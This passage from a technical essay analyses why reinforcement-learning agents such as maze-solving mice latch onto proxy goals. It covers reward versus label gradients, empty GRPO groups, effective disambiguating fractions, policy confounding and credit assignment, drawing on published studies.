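Thousands of disambiguating levels in the corner maze helped the mouse less than a few hundred minority images helped the bird classifier, probably partly because the two get different kinds of feedback. The classifier gets the correct label whatever it predicted, but the mouse gets a score only for the route it took, and a score of zero does not show which route would have earned more.

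### A model with two goals

A small model gives an idea of how much this can matter. It is an illustration, not a published result. In each episode the agent makes one decision, to follow the true goal or the proxy. It follows the true goal with the choice probability q, where

q = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

and θ is the only parameter that training can change. In a share α of episodes, the true goal earns a reward of 1 and the proxy earns 0. The remaining episodes are ambiguous and reward both choices equally, so on average they leave θ where it is.

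Suppose each disambiguating episode comes with a label that identifies the right choice. Supervised training then raises ln q, whose derivative with respect to θ is 1 − q. Averaged over all episodes, the expected gradient is

α(1 − q)

If the agent gets a reward instead, training raises its expected reward, which in a disambiguating episode is simply q. The derivative of q is q(1 − q), so the expected gradient is

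αq(1 − q)

The extra factor of q appears because the agent has to make the right choice before it can earn a reward for it. A policy-gradient method multiplies an episode's return by the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule out for whole episodes and lists the use of rewards instead of labels among the core features that a theory of deep RL has to capture. When the agent follows the proxy in a disambiguating episode, the return is 0, so the product is also 0. At q = 0.01, the expected gradient is 0.99α with labels and 0.0099α with rewards, a hundred times smaller.

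To turn gradients into training times, let θ change continuously at a rate equal to the expected gradient, an idealization known as gradient flow. Since dq/dθ = q(1 − q), the time needed to move q from one value to another is

- with labels, (1/α) ∫ dq / [q(1 − q)²]
- with rewards, (1/α) ∫ dq / [q²(1 − q)²]

| Change in q | Time with labels | Time with rewards | Rewarded share that matches 2% labeled |
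|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 7.9/α | 1,013/α | None (it would exceed 100%) |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 5.6/α | 108/α | 39% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.1/α | 13.3/α | 8.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 10.2/α | 13.3/α | 2.6% |

How many rewarded episodes it takes to match a labeled example therefore depends on how often the agent already follows the true goal. If it does so 1% of the time, 2% of labeled examples have the same effect as 39% of rewarded episodes. If it follows each goal half the time, the two percentages are nearly equal. When q starts low, the training time grows roughly in proportion to 1/q with rewards, but only with the logarithm of 1/q with labels. Raising q from 1% to 2% takes nearly half of the 108/α needed with rewards.

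This could help explain the corner maze. If the mouse had settled on the corner and went for displaced cheese 1% of the time, only about 150 of the 15,600 disambiguating levels it met at α = 1% would have rewarded it for doing so. That is fewer than the minority images in Waterbirds. No one has reported q for that mouse, so this is only a guess.

### The same gap in trained networks

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the result. For any single input, the expected policy gradient is at most a constant times STD^(2/3), where STD is the standard deviation of the reward. If nearly everything the model is likely to output earns the same reward, the gradient almost vanishes, even when that reward is poor. The bound also covers PPO at the start of each round of updates. For linear models with unrelated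 inputs, training time grows at least as fast as 1/STD² with rewards, but no faster than ln(1/STD) with labels. With a 0/1 reward, STD² is q(1 − q), so this agrees with the two-goal model.

They also tested larger networks in a setting close to the model. They first trained each network to spread its probability evenly over several randomly chosen labels per input. They then gave each input one correct label, worth +1, and made every other label worth −1. For some inputs, the correct label was not among those the network had learned to give. They computed the expected gradient exactly, so the network did not have to sample the right label by chance. On handwritten digits, small photographs and sentence pairs, training on rewards still failed to reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, while training on labels quickly reached the maximum.

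*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, once with the labels as usual and once by having it sample a class from its own predicted probabilities, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The network started with about a 0.1% chance of guessing correctly. It improved steadily with labels, but with plain rewards its chance was still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps, and a very large number of guesses per image did not help. The researchers point out that the failure may be due to starting from scratch, since a pretrained model gets usable gradients from the same algorithm. The two-goal model also predicts this, because a pretrained model often starts with a much higher q.

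A poor starting policy can slow learning even in a tiny problem. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation with a single state and a handful of actions in which a badly initialized policy spent about 8 million iterations near a wrong action. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions, made convergence much faster. But when Razin and colleagues tried the bonus on the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, it lowered the training reward from 0.101 to 0.080 or less. A language model has so many possible outputs that spreading probability across them is unlikely to put much of it on a good answer.

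### What the model leaves out

The two-goal model has one parameter that nothing else affects, whereas in a network, ambiguous and disambiguating episodes change the same weights. In the first section, for example, majority images strengthened the one-weight classifier's reliance on the background. Ambiguous episodes may likewise strengthen features that serve the proxy, which would mean the times in the table are too short. Shared features can also help, because learning to approach the cheese in one maze makes the mouse more likely to approach it in others.

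Gradient flow also leaves out noise. Each ambiguous episode pushes θ toward whichever choice the agent happened to make, and these pushes cancel only on average. Most algorithms reduce the noise by subtracting a learned baseline, an estimate of the agent's usual return in that situation. With a perfect baseline, ambiguous episodes don't push θ in either direction. For α = 2% and q = 0.01, an algorithm must average about 50 episodes with labels, 4,900 with rewards and a perfect baseline, or 250,000 with rewards and no baseline before the expected gradient is as large as its random error. A baseline therefore helps a great deal, but it doesn't change the expected gradient or remove the factor of q.

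Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent size. With exact gradients and only one parameter, this would remove most of the difference between labels and rewards. But in practice, as Razin and colleagues explain, a batch contains many inputs and the optimizer rescales their combined gradient, so inputs with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing. All of their experiments described here used Adam. They tried learning rates 10 to 1,000 times higher on NarrativeQA, and these too lowered the reward.

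### Sparse rewards

With only two choices, a failure at least implies that the other choice was right. In a real task, it may imply very little. A mouse that ends up in the corner with no reward could have gone to many other squares, and a reward of zero does not identify the one with the cheese. It does not even show that the mouse had the wrong goal, since the mouse may have got lost or walls may have cut it off from the cheese. Rewards are sparse when almost all of the agent's possible actions earn the same amount, usually nothing. Noise or a long delay before the reward makes the cause of a failure even harder to identify.

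Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the extreme case in which the agent never succeeds. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a graph with ten branches of ten nodes and asked for the path from the center to a particular endpoint. The model never found the path, and its success rate stayed at zero under four RL methods, including some designed for sparse rewards. One of these, VinePPO, scores each step of the model's reasoning by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. If every attempt fails, that estimate is zero before and after each step, so every score is zero.

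Adding easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, as half of the training set taught the model to solve the hard graphs as well, with no change to the algorithm. Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. When the easy graphs had two branches of five nodes, the model often explored just two branches before answering. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections instead of searching. In both cases, the training reward leveled off at around 0.5, about what the model would get by solving only the easy half.

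Prakash and Buvanesh's failed mixtures look a lot like the mazes, although the two were not studying proxy goals. The easy graphs were ambiguous because they rewarded a shortcut as much as a real search. The hard graphs, which made up half of the training data, were disambiguating, but the model kept using the shortcut because it almost never succeeded on them. A nominal fraction of 50% helps little if q is close to zero.

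### Groups of rollouts

Many language models learn from rewards through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Instead of learning a baseline, GRPO has the model answer each prompt several times. Each answer is called a rollout, and its advantage is

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the formula divides zero by zero. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, so the group contributes no gradient from the reward.

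We can treat a disambiguating prompt as a choice between two goals, where each of eight rollouts follows the true goal with probability q = 0.01. The chance that all eight follow the proxy is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. If exactly one rollout follows the true goal, the group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success then gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.38. Without dividing by the standard deviation, these values would be 0.875 and −0.125. GRPO thus triples the weight of a lone success, but every advantage is zero in the 92% of groups with no success.

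In the two-goal model, the gradient from a group equals the standard deviation of its 0/1 rewards. It is 0 when all the rewards are the same, 0.33 for one success in eight, and 0.5 for an even split. For GRPO in general, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves an upper bound on the gradient that is also proportional to the standard deviation, so the bound is highest when successes and failures are equally common.

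| Training signal | Expected gradient at q = 0.01 | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.99α | 5.6/α | 10.2/α |
| 0/1 reward | 0.0099α | 108/α | 13.3/α |
| GRPO with 8 rollouts | 0.026α | 44/α | 6.4/α |

With GRPO, about 16% of prompts, rather than 39%, would have to be disambiguating to match 2% labeled examples, though each prompt requires eight rollouts. Above q = 0.5, GRPO is faster than training on labels at the same learning rate, because dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to rare failures.

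*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares these methods by writing each one's expected gradient as a weight times the gradient of p, where p is the chance of success on an input. In the limit of many rollouts, the weight is 1 for plain rewards, 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and 1/p for labels. The paper also proposes MaxRL, an algorithm that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. Its weight approaches 1/p as the number of rollouts grows. On ImageNet, MaxRL came close to ordinary training on labels when it had at least 1,024 rollouts per image. With eight rollouts at q = 0.01, however, its expected gradient in the two-goal model is only about 0.07α, because most groups contain no success for it to weight more heavily.

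PPO and GRPO also limit how fast a rare choice can become common, which supervised training does not. Both stop increasing a choice's probability once it reaches a set multiple of its value at the start of the round, usually 1.2. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an RL system from ByteDance, gives the example that a choice with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 is effectively unlimited. At that pace, going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 22 rounds, even if every round includes a success. ByteDance's system raises the multiple to 1.28, which would cut this to about 16 rounds.

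### How many groups give no signal

Few papers report the share of groups with no signal. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct figure, from a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced groups with identical rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

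If problems were spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, only 2/9 of the groups, or 22%, would be uniform. The actual share is much higher, so most of the problems must have been either very easy or very hard for the model. This fits an observation in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO tends to push the success rate on each prompt toward 0 or 1.

We can't tell from the figure how often disambiguating prompts are wasted, because it combines groups in which every attempt succeeded with groups in which every attempt failed. The rise during training probably comes from prompts the model has mastered, since *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts with perfect accuracy kept growing in its own run. Yu and colleagues also measured only one run on one dataset.

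Other evidence is indirect. ByteDance's system uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and keeps generating until the batch is full. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that this meant generating up to 3 to 9 times more samples for each batch. Many of the discarded samples were usable but didn't fit in the batch, so the share discarded for being in all-correct or all-wrong groups was lower than the roughly two thirds to nine tenths these figures would suggest.

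Dynamic sampling could in principle greatly increase the share of disambiguating prompts in a batch. In the two-goal model, ambiguous prompts always produce uniform groups, so the filter removes them all and every remaining group separates the two goals. But with α = 2% and q = 0.01, only about one group in 650 would pass, so filling a batch would take a lot of sampling. Real ambiguous prompts also produce mixed groups whenever the model sometimes makes mistakes on them, and these would fill the batch long before the disambiguating prompts did.

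*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the related criticism that dynamic sampling mostly discards hard prompts because it uses the same group size for every prompt, so training concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. The paper proposes using more rollouts on hard prompts, but the number needed grows quickly as the success rate falls. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the expected number of rollouts needed to see at least one success and one failure is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. That is about 10 rollouts when p is 10%, and about 100 when it is 1%.

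Results with dynamic sampling are mixed. In *DAPO*, adding it raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a smaller study with eight rollouts, found that dynamic sampling held back further improvement once accuracy had peaked.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) suggests that it may be inefficient because the filter magnifies the average penalty for a failure much more than the average credit for a success. At q = 0.01 with eight rollouts, a failure shares its group with a success only about 7% of the time, so the average penalty grows about fifteenfold when the filter removes the uniform groups. But the advantages in each group still sum to zero, so total credit and total penalty remain equal. In the two-goal model, the asymmetry is harmless because making the proxy less likely makes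 the true goal more likely. It matters more when there are many wrong answers, because making one less likely may only make the others more likely.

### Demonstrations and preference pairs

Behavior cloning, a form of imitation learning, trains an agent to match a demonstrator's actions, so each demonstrated action serves as a label. If the demonstrator goes for the cheese in a disambiguating maze, the gradient in the two-goal model is α(1 − q), just as for a classifier. The lessons from supervised learning about the share and number of minority examples, reweighting and memorization should therefore apply fairly directly.

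The share of disambiguating demonstrations can overstate the share of disambiguating labels, because only some actions in a demonstration separate the goals. Suppose every demonstration lasts 50 steps, and in a disambiguating maze the routes to the cheese and the corner are the same for the first 40. If 5% of the demonstrations come from such mazes, only 1% of the labeled actions favor the cheese over the corner.

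Imitation also has a problem that image classification lacks. The agent learns from the situations the demonstrator got into, but when it acts alone, its mistakes lead it into different ones. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reviews this problem of compounding errors and a standard remedy, DAgger, in which the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Without something like it, an agent that is accurate on held-out demonstrations may still fail to reach the cheese.

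A few demonstrations can still be valuable preparation for RL. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues found that an initial supervised phase raised the final training reward from 0.101 to 0.537. Using 1% of the labeled inputs and 40% of the training steps in that phase still gave 96% of the full phase's reward. The two-goal model may explain why so little is enough. At the same α, labels take 2.5/α to raise q from 0.01 to 0.1, and rewards then take 13.3/α to raise it to 0.5, for a total of about 16/α, compared with 108/α with rewards alone. For a proxy goal, though, the labeled inputs would have to include cases where the two goals require different behavior. Labels on ambiguous cases could make the agent more skilled without changing which goal it prefers.

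Preference pairs are a further intermediate case. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on these judgments much as a classifier trains on labels. Let θ₀ be the value of θ at the start of training, and let β set how strongly DPO ties the model to that starting point. If one response follows the true goal, the other follows the proxy, and the judge prefers the true goal, the gradient in the two-goal model is

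β / (1 + e^(β(θ − θ₀)))

At the start this equals β/2, however small q is. With β = 0.1, lowering the starting q from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the time for q to reach 0.5 by about 1.6. The factor is 1.4 with labels and 9.4 with rewards, so preference pairs behave much more like labels.

That advantage depends on where the responses come from. If the model writes both responses and q is 0.01, only about 2% of the pairs for disambiguating prompts contain one response of each kind. If people or a different model write some of the responses, every such pair can contain both kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the pairs train a separate reward model instead. The lessons from supervised learning then apply to the reward model, which needs enough pairs that separate the two goals. The policy still learns from the reward model's scores, so its progress again depends on how often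 it tries the higher-scoring behavior.

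## How the agent's own behaviour changes the data it sees

In supervised learning, the dataset's minority fraction is fixed, so every pass through Waterbirds includes the same 240 minority images. In RL, the designer chooses the levels, but the policy determines which parts of them the agent visits and what it does there. So the same 2% of disambiguating levels can give one policy plenty of evidence about the true goal and another almost none.

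### From nominal to effective fraction

Some levels meant to disambiguate can't do so, whatever the agent does. In Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate disambiguating mazes by putting a wall on each square with 25% probability, then placing the cheese and the mouse on random free squares. They don't require a path between the two, so some mazes have no solution. In roughly one maze in 169, the cheese lands in the corner by chance. They note that both kinds of level weaken the training signal for the true goal "as if to reduce α".

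Disambiguating episodes can also be lost in the other two games. In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the episode, so the dish can block the only route to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, all the keys may lie on a shortest path through the chests, so a mouse that overvalues keys can collect them without taking a longer route.

A maze may also distinguish the goals only weakly. The corner proxy rewards only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse can touch the corner and then go to the cheese. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a 20-step detour reduces the return by about 2%. The maze still counts as disambiguating when C is 0, but such a mouse has little incentive to change its behaviour.

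Even in a level that separates the goals, the agent has to reach the point where they call for different actions. In an open maze, that may be the starting square. In the Monster Gridworld of Shah and colleagues, it comes late, because shields lose their value only once the monsters are gone, and an agent that can't get rid of the monsters never gets that far. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that dies early never reaches a coin farther on. The agent misses less of this disambiguating data as it becomes more skilled, and it can gain that skill just as well on ambiguous levels as on disambiguating ones.

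Finally, the agent has to try the true goal once it gets there, and it does so with choice probability q. In the previous section's example, with groups of eight attempts and q = 0.01, only about 7.7% of groups contain an attempt in which the agent tries the true goal and give a signal.

Suppose that 2% of levels are nominally disambiguating, 80% of those are solvable and really do separate the goals, and the agent reaches the fork in half of the remainder. The effective fraction is then

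0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.077 ≈ 0.0006

or about 0.06%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how quickly moderate losses add up.

| Stage | Groups left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Nominally disambiguating | 2,000 |
| Solvable and truly disambiguating | 1,600 |
| Agent reaches the fork | 800 |
| Group contains a usable contrast | 62 |

Blond men, the rare group in CelebA, make up 0.85% of the training images, about fourteen times this effective fraction. So the advice that "a few percent is enough" means something quite different when the percentage is of levels rather than of the training data.

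Each factor in the product must be a share of what remains after the previous stage. Multiplying overall averages would give the wrong answer if, for example, the agent were more likely to follow the proxy in the levels where it reaches the fork.

The last factor changes during training, and the effective fraction changes with it:

| q | Groups with a usable contrast | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|
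| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.46% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.79% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.46% |

The fall at the bottom of the table is harmless because by then the agent usually follows the true goal. At the top, an agent that strongly prefers the proxy produces very little of the evidence that would correct it. The first two losses keep the effective fraction below 0.8% even at its highest.

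The right fix depends on which stage loses the most episodes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues already compute shortest paths in their mazes to find the best possible return, and a designer could use the same calculation to remove unsolvable mazes before training. Starting some episodes near the fork would help an agent that rarely gets there. Neither change would help much if the agent always reaches the fork and takes the same turn.

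### Levels, episodes and time steps

So far α has been a share of levels, but researchers can also count episodes or time steps, and the results can differ a lot. A Cheese in the Corner episode ends when the mouse gets the cheese or after 128 steps. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse needs 15 steps to finish an ambiguous maze. In a disambiguating maze it walks to the corner, finds nothing, and may loiter there until time runs out. If α is 2% and every episode uses a new maze, disambiguating mazes take up

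(0.02 × 128) / (0.02 × 128 + 0.98 × 15) ≈ 15%

of all time steps. Most of that time is spent in an empty corner, so the share of steps has grown sevenfold without the mouse learning any more about the cheese.

The result also depends on how the experiment allocates steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues run the mouse for 128 steps in each maze before drawing a new one. If the mouse restarts in the same maze when it finishes early, as this arrangement implies, it goes through eight or nine episodes in an ambiguous maze but only one in a disambiguating maze.

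| Arrangement, with α = 2% | Share of levels | Share of episodes | Share of time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New maze after every episode | 2% | 2% | 15% |
| 128 steps in every maze | 2% | 0.24% | 2% |

All three shares return to about 2% once the mouse goes straight for the cheese everywhere. In Cheese on a Dish they stay close together, because reaching the dish ends the episode and the agent has no time to linger. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues end the episode when the agent reaches the coin, so an agent that misses it can spend a long time at the far wall.

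A single paper may describe its datasets in different units. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze dataset by episodes, with 6,000 that have the goal in the top right corner and 200 (3.2%) that have it in a random place. It describes a traffic dataset by data points, and a misleading cue gives the right answer for 98% of them. Comparing the two percentages would require knowing how long the episodes are.

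A threshold is probably best measured in episodes where the agent faces a choice between the goals. Time steps also matter, because PPO averages its loss over them and idle steps displace other experience from the batch.

### Correlations that the policy creates

The mazes and CoinRun levels contain a deliberate correlation between the true goal and a proxy. An agent can also create a correlation that the environment lacks. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it in a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze.

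The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it. It has to reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The best policy is to take the upper row after a green signal and the lower row after a purple one. An agent that always does this no longer needs its memory, because it can infer the signal from the row it is in.

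Nothing in the maze links the row to the signal. An agent that picks a row at random picks the mismatched one half the time, so its experience shows clearly that location isn't enough. If it picks the wrong row in only 1% of episodes, mismatches make up 1% of its data. The minority fraction is therefore the agent's own error rate, which successful training drives toward zero.

Suau and colleagues define the effect using a state representation Φ, which keeps some of the variables the agent has observed and drops the rest. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state s and action a,

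R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives in the usual way. The "do" on the right means setting the variables in Φ by intervention, so that every state that shares those values counts, including ones the policy never visits. Under the best policy, standing at the green goal always means a reward of +1. For an agent that someone has put there, the reward could be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

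To test this, they trained agents with PPO in the ordinary maze and evaluated them in a version with ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip from one row to the other. Averaged over ten training runs, the return on the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as the agents settled into their preferred routes. The agents lost their earlier ability to cope with a slip, although the training maze had not changed.

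Two other gridworlds showed the same pattern. In Key2Door, the agent picks up a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other, but cannot see whether it has the key. It learns to treat being near the door as proof of having the key, and fails when an episode starts there. In Diversion, the agent always sees its row and column, but its usual route never leaves the top row, so it learns to ignore the row. It is then confused when a road sign forces it into the bottom row.

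These environments are tiny, and Suau and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how common the problem is in realistic ones. But they cite earlier findings that agents in deterministic environments can use a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to work out how far an episode has progressed. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, lists five studies with evidence of policy confounding. It contrasts them with research on imitation learning, where the agent doesn't help create the spurious correlation.

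In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion by studying exploration. They show that an agent can mistake a spurious correlation for a cause even when it collects its own data, and that it can then fail catastrophically after a mild change in the environment. When exploration is insufficient, the problem affects many algorithms, including some with a PAC-MDP guarantee, a formal guarantee that they will act nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Such a guarantee covers the situations the agent meets in training, much as the policies in the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are near-optimal only on the training levels.

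A designer who checked every level of the Frozen T-Maze for misleading correlations would find none, so checking the levels is not enough. Someone would also have to check the episodes that the trained policy produces.

### Learning from another agent's data

If an agent's own behavior can hide the evidence, one possible remedy is to have another agent collect the data. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested what happens when a learner doesn't control what it sees. They paired two agents with the same architecture. The active agent played Atari games and learned from its experience, while the passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order but never acted during training. The idea comes from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein in which two young animals saw the same things, but only the one that controlled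 their movements developed normal vision.

Both agents used Double DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The active agent played for 200 million steps. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent. Fujimoto and colleagues had seen this result in 2019, and Ostrovski and colleagues replicated it across 57 Atari games and several simpler tasks. After 100 million steps, the two agents gave different actions the highest estimate in, on average, more than 75% of the states the active agent visited.

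The two agents had the same share of informative episodes, however those are counted. But the data contained the active agent's mistakes and not the passive agent's. For example, a mouse that learns by watching another mouse go straight to the cheese rarely sees what happens when a mouse goes to an empty corner, so it may keep overestimating the corner's value. A mouse that acts on the same overestimate finds the corner empty and can correct its estimate.

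Several other explanations did not fit the results. Giving the passive agent the same learning targets as the active one closed only a small part of the gap, and extra updates on the same data widened it. In another experiment, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original, and continued to train the copy on data from the original's play. The copy started with the original's weights, and so with a good policy, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

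Letting the passive agent generate some of its own data did help. When 10% to 20% of each batch came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. These results suggest that recorded disambiguating episodes will work better alongside the agent's own attempts than in place of them. The percentages aren't thresholds for α, however, because none of the games had both a true goal and a proxy. The experiments also used value-based agents, and the right mixture for PPO or language models could be quite different.

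### Exploration, replay and offline data

Several common techniques make the training data depend less on the current policy. The simplest is to make the agent's actions more random, either with an entropy bonus or by replacing some actions with random ones. Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of PPO's actions in the Frozen T-Maze, and performance on the icy version no longer fell after training converged. The route takes eight moves, so about 83% of episodes contained at least one replacement. They added noise to the environment instead of raising the entropy bonus because a bonus doesn't guarantee any particular rate of exploration.

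Random actions rarely take an agent far from its usual route. Suppose 10% of a mouse's moves are random and it can go in four directions. The chance of a particular wrong turn is 2.5%, which may be enough to find cheese one step off its path. If the cheese is three steps away, the mouse needs about three such moves in a row, because otherwise the policy steers it back. The chance of that sequence is roughly 1 in 64,000. This may be why the noise was not always enough in Key2Door, where the agent would have to wander a long way without the key.

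Noise also lowers performance. In the Atari experiments, more random play by the active agent narrowed the gap between it and the passive agent, but the active agent did worse in games that need precise control. With enough noise, the best policy changes too. If the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff, an agent that sometimes moves at random should take a longer route. In a real factory or hospital, random actions may be too dangerous to allow.

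An exploration bonus rewards the agent for visiting states it has rarely seen, which can take it much farther than random steps would. A mouse that explores the whole maze will eventually find the cheese. Because the bonus is an additional reward, the designer has to remove it or keep it small to prevent the agent from learning to value novelty for its own sake. The bonus also rewards visits to all unfamiliar squares equally, whether or not they help to tell the goals apart.

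Unlike PPO, an off-policy method such as DQN can store episodes from earlier policies in a replay buffer and train on them again. The agent can then learn many times from a single episode in which it happened to reach displaced cheese, much as a supervised learner trains repeatedly on a minority image.

In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN with a buffer of 100,000 steps kept performing optimally on ice long after it had converged, but with a buffer of 10,000 steps its performance fell. The exploration rate went from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the small buffer held only the agent's preferred routes. The large buffer still held some exploratory episodes until step 120,000. Keeping the final exploration rate at 10% also prevented the drop in performance with the small buffer.

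A larger buffer may only postpone the loss, because most buffers delete the oldest experience first. Ostrovski and colleagues similarly found that a larger buffer for the passive agent mostly slowed its decline and didn't prevent it. Larger buffers also take more memory and contain more data from outdated policies.

Offline RL trains entirely on recorded episodes, so the share of disambiguating episodes is fixed, as in supervised learning. The recordings can also include successes that the agent would rarely have achieved on its own. Gupta and colleagues used Conservative Q-Learning, which counters overestimation by lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. Random-goal episodes made up 3.2% of their maze dataset. Agents that sampled the data uniformly still went to the top right corner in some mazes where the goal was elsewhere, including mazes that took skill to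 navigate.

They then tried active sampling, which picks the data points on which several copies of the value network disagree most, or on which the prediction error is largest. This method needs no labels for the disambiguating episodes. In the maze, it matched the best result of uniform sampling in half the training steps, but the final rewards were similar. In the traffic task, the misleading cue made uniform sampling take four times as long to converge, while active sampling with the cue performed about as well as uniform sampling without it.

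The benefit was larger in Enduro, a racing game in which the researchers displayed the agent's previous action on the screen. Active sampling raised the reward by about 40%, and with 70% of the data it still beat uniform sampling on the full set. Only a few of the 20 Atari games they tried showed the problem, and they chose Enduro because it did so consistently. Better sampling also can't add cases that nobody recorded, and the penalty on rare actions makes it harder for the agent to move beyond the recorded data.

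### Seeking out the informative case

An agent's control over its own data can also be an advantage. If the training photographs don't show whether the bird or the background determines the label, a classifier depends on being given a photograph that separates the two, whereas an agent facing the same kind of ambiguity can act to produce an episode that resolves it.

Suppose a mouse treats "the cheese gives the reward" and "the corner gives the reward" as hypotheses to test. In the first solvable maze where the cheese is not in the corner, it visits the cheese and receives a reward, which confirms the first hypothesis. With α at 2% and 80% of those mazes solvable, the mouse needs about 63 episodes on average to get this result. A mouse that visits displaced cheese only 1% of the time needs about 6,250 episodes on average for its first success, and a policy-gradient update after one success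 changes its behavior only slightly.

Lyle and colleagues designed an exploration strategy along these lines, in which the agent tests causal hypotheses by interacting with its environment. They report that it avoided causal confusion better than the best existing methods and improved generalization on a range of tasks. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) applies a related idea to imitation. Its imitators had learned to rely on the previous action, which was among their inputs. The researchers used queries to an expert or further attempts in the environment to find out which inputs really mattered, aiming to avoid the large number of expert queries that some earlier methods needed.

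Ordinary RL algorithms don't carry out such tests deliberately. A policy gradient gives an action no credit for revealing which of two goals is right. Testing also reduces reward whenever the hypothesis is wrong, so an agent trained only on return will tend to stop experimenting once its current habit works well.

How much an agent can learn by exploring also depends on where the correlation comes from. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent can deliberately take the wrong row in any episode and discover that location isn't a reliable guide. If every maze has the cheese in the corner, exploring can't show the mouse what happens when the cheese is elsewhere, and only the designer can provide that case.

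## Credit assignment in long episodes

Suppose a mouse strays from its usual route and reaches displaced cheese on its 40th move. The reward shows that the 40 moves together were worthwhile, but not which of them mattered. The crucial one may have been a left turn at step 12, while others were detours. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward. A classifier doesn't have this problem with Waterbirds, because each label belongs to one prediction about one image.

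The simplest policy-gradient method credits every action in an episode with the same return and relies on averaging. Over many episodes, useless actions appear about equally often in good and bad ones, so only useful actions stay associated with reward. How much averaging this requires affects how many disambiguating episodes an agent needs.

### Episodes needed at one decision

The following estimate is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that at a single fork the agent takes the route to the true goal with choice probability q, and the route to the proxy otherwise. Let Δ, the return at stake, be the average difference in return between the two routes. Let σ be the standard deviation of returns from all other causes, such as the layout, luck and the agent's other choices, and assume σ is the same on both routes.

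After N disambiguating episodes, the agent has taken the true route about qN times and the proxy route about (1 − q)N times. The difference between the two average returns is an estimate of Δ, with variance

σ²/(qN) + σ²/((1 − q)N) = σ² / (q(1 − q)N)

If Δ has to be k times as large as the standard error of this estimate, the number of episodes needed is

N = k²σ² / (q(1 − q)Δ²)

A policy gradient with a good baseline gives the same formula for N. In the two-goal model, the summed gradient has an expected size of Nq(1 − q)Δ and a random error of σ√(Nq(1 − q)), and the formula follows from setting their ratio to k. With k = 3, the estimate points the wrong way about once in 700 times.

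| Situation, with k = 3 and σ = 1 | Disambiguating episodes needed |
|---|---|
| q = 0.5, Δ = 1 | 36 |
| The same, but the reward comes 100 steps later at a discount of 0.99 | About 270 |
| The same delay, and q = 0.05 | About 1,400 |

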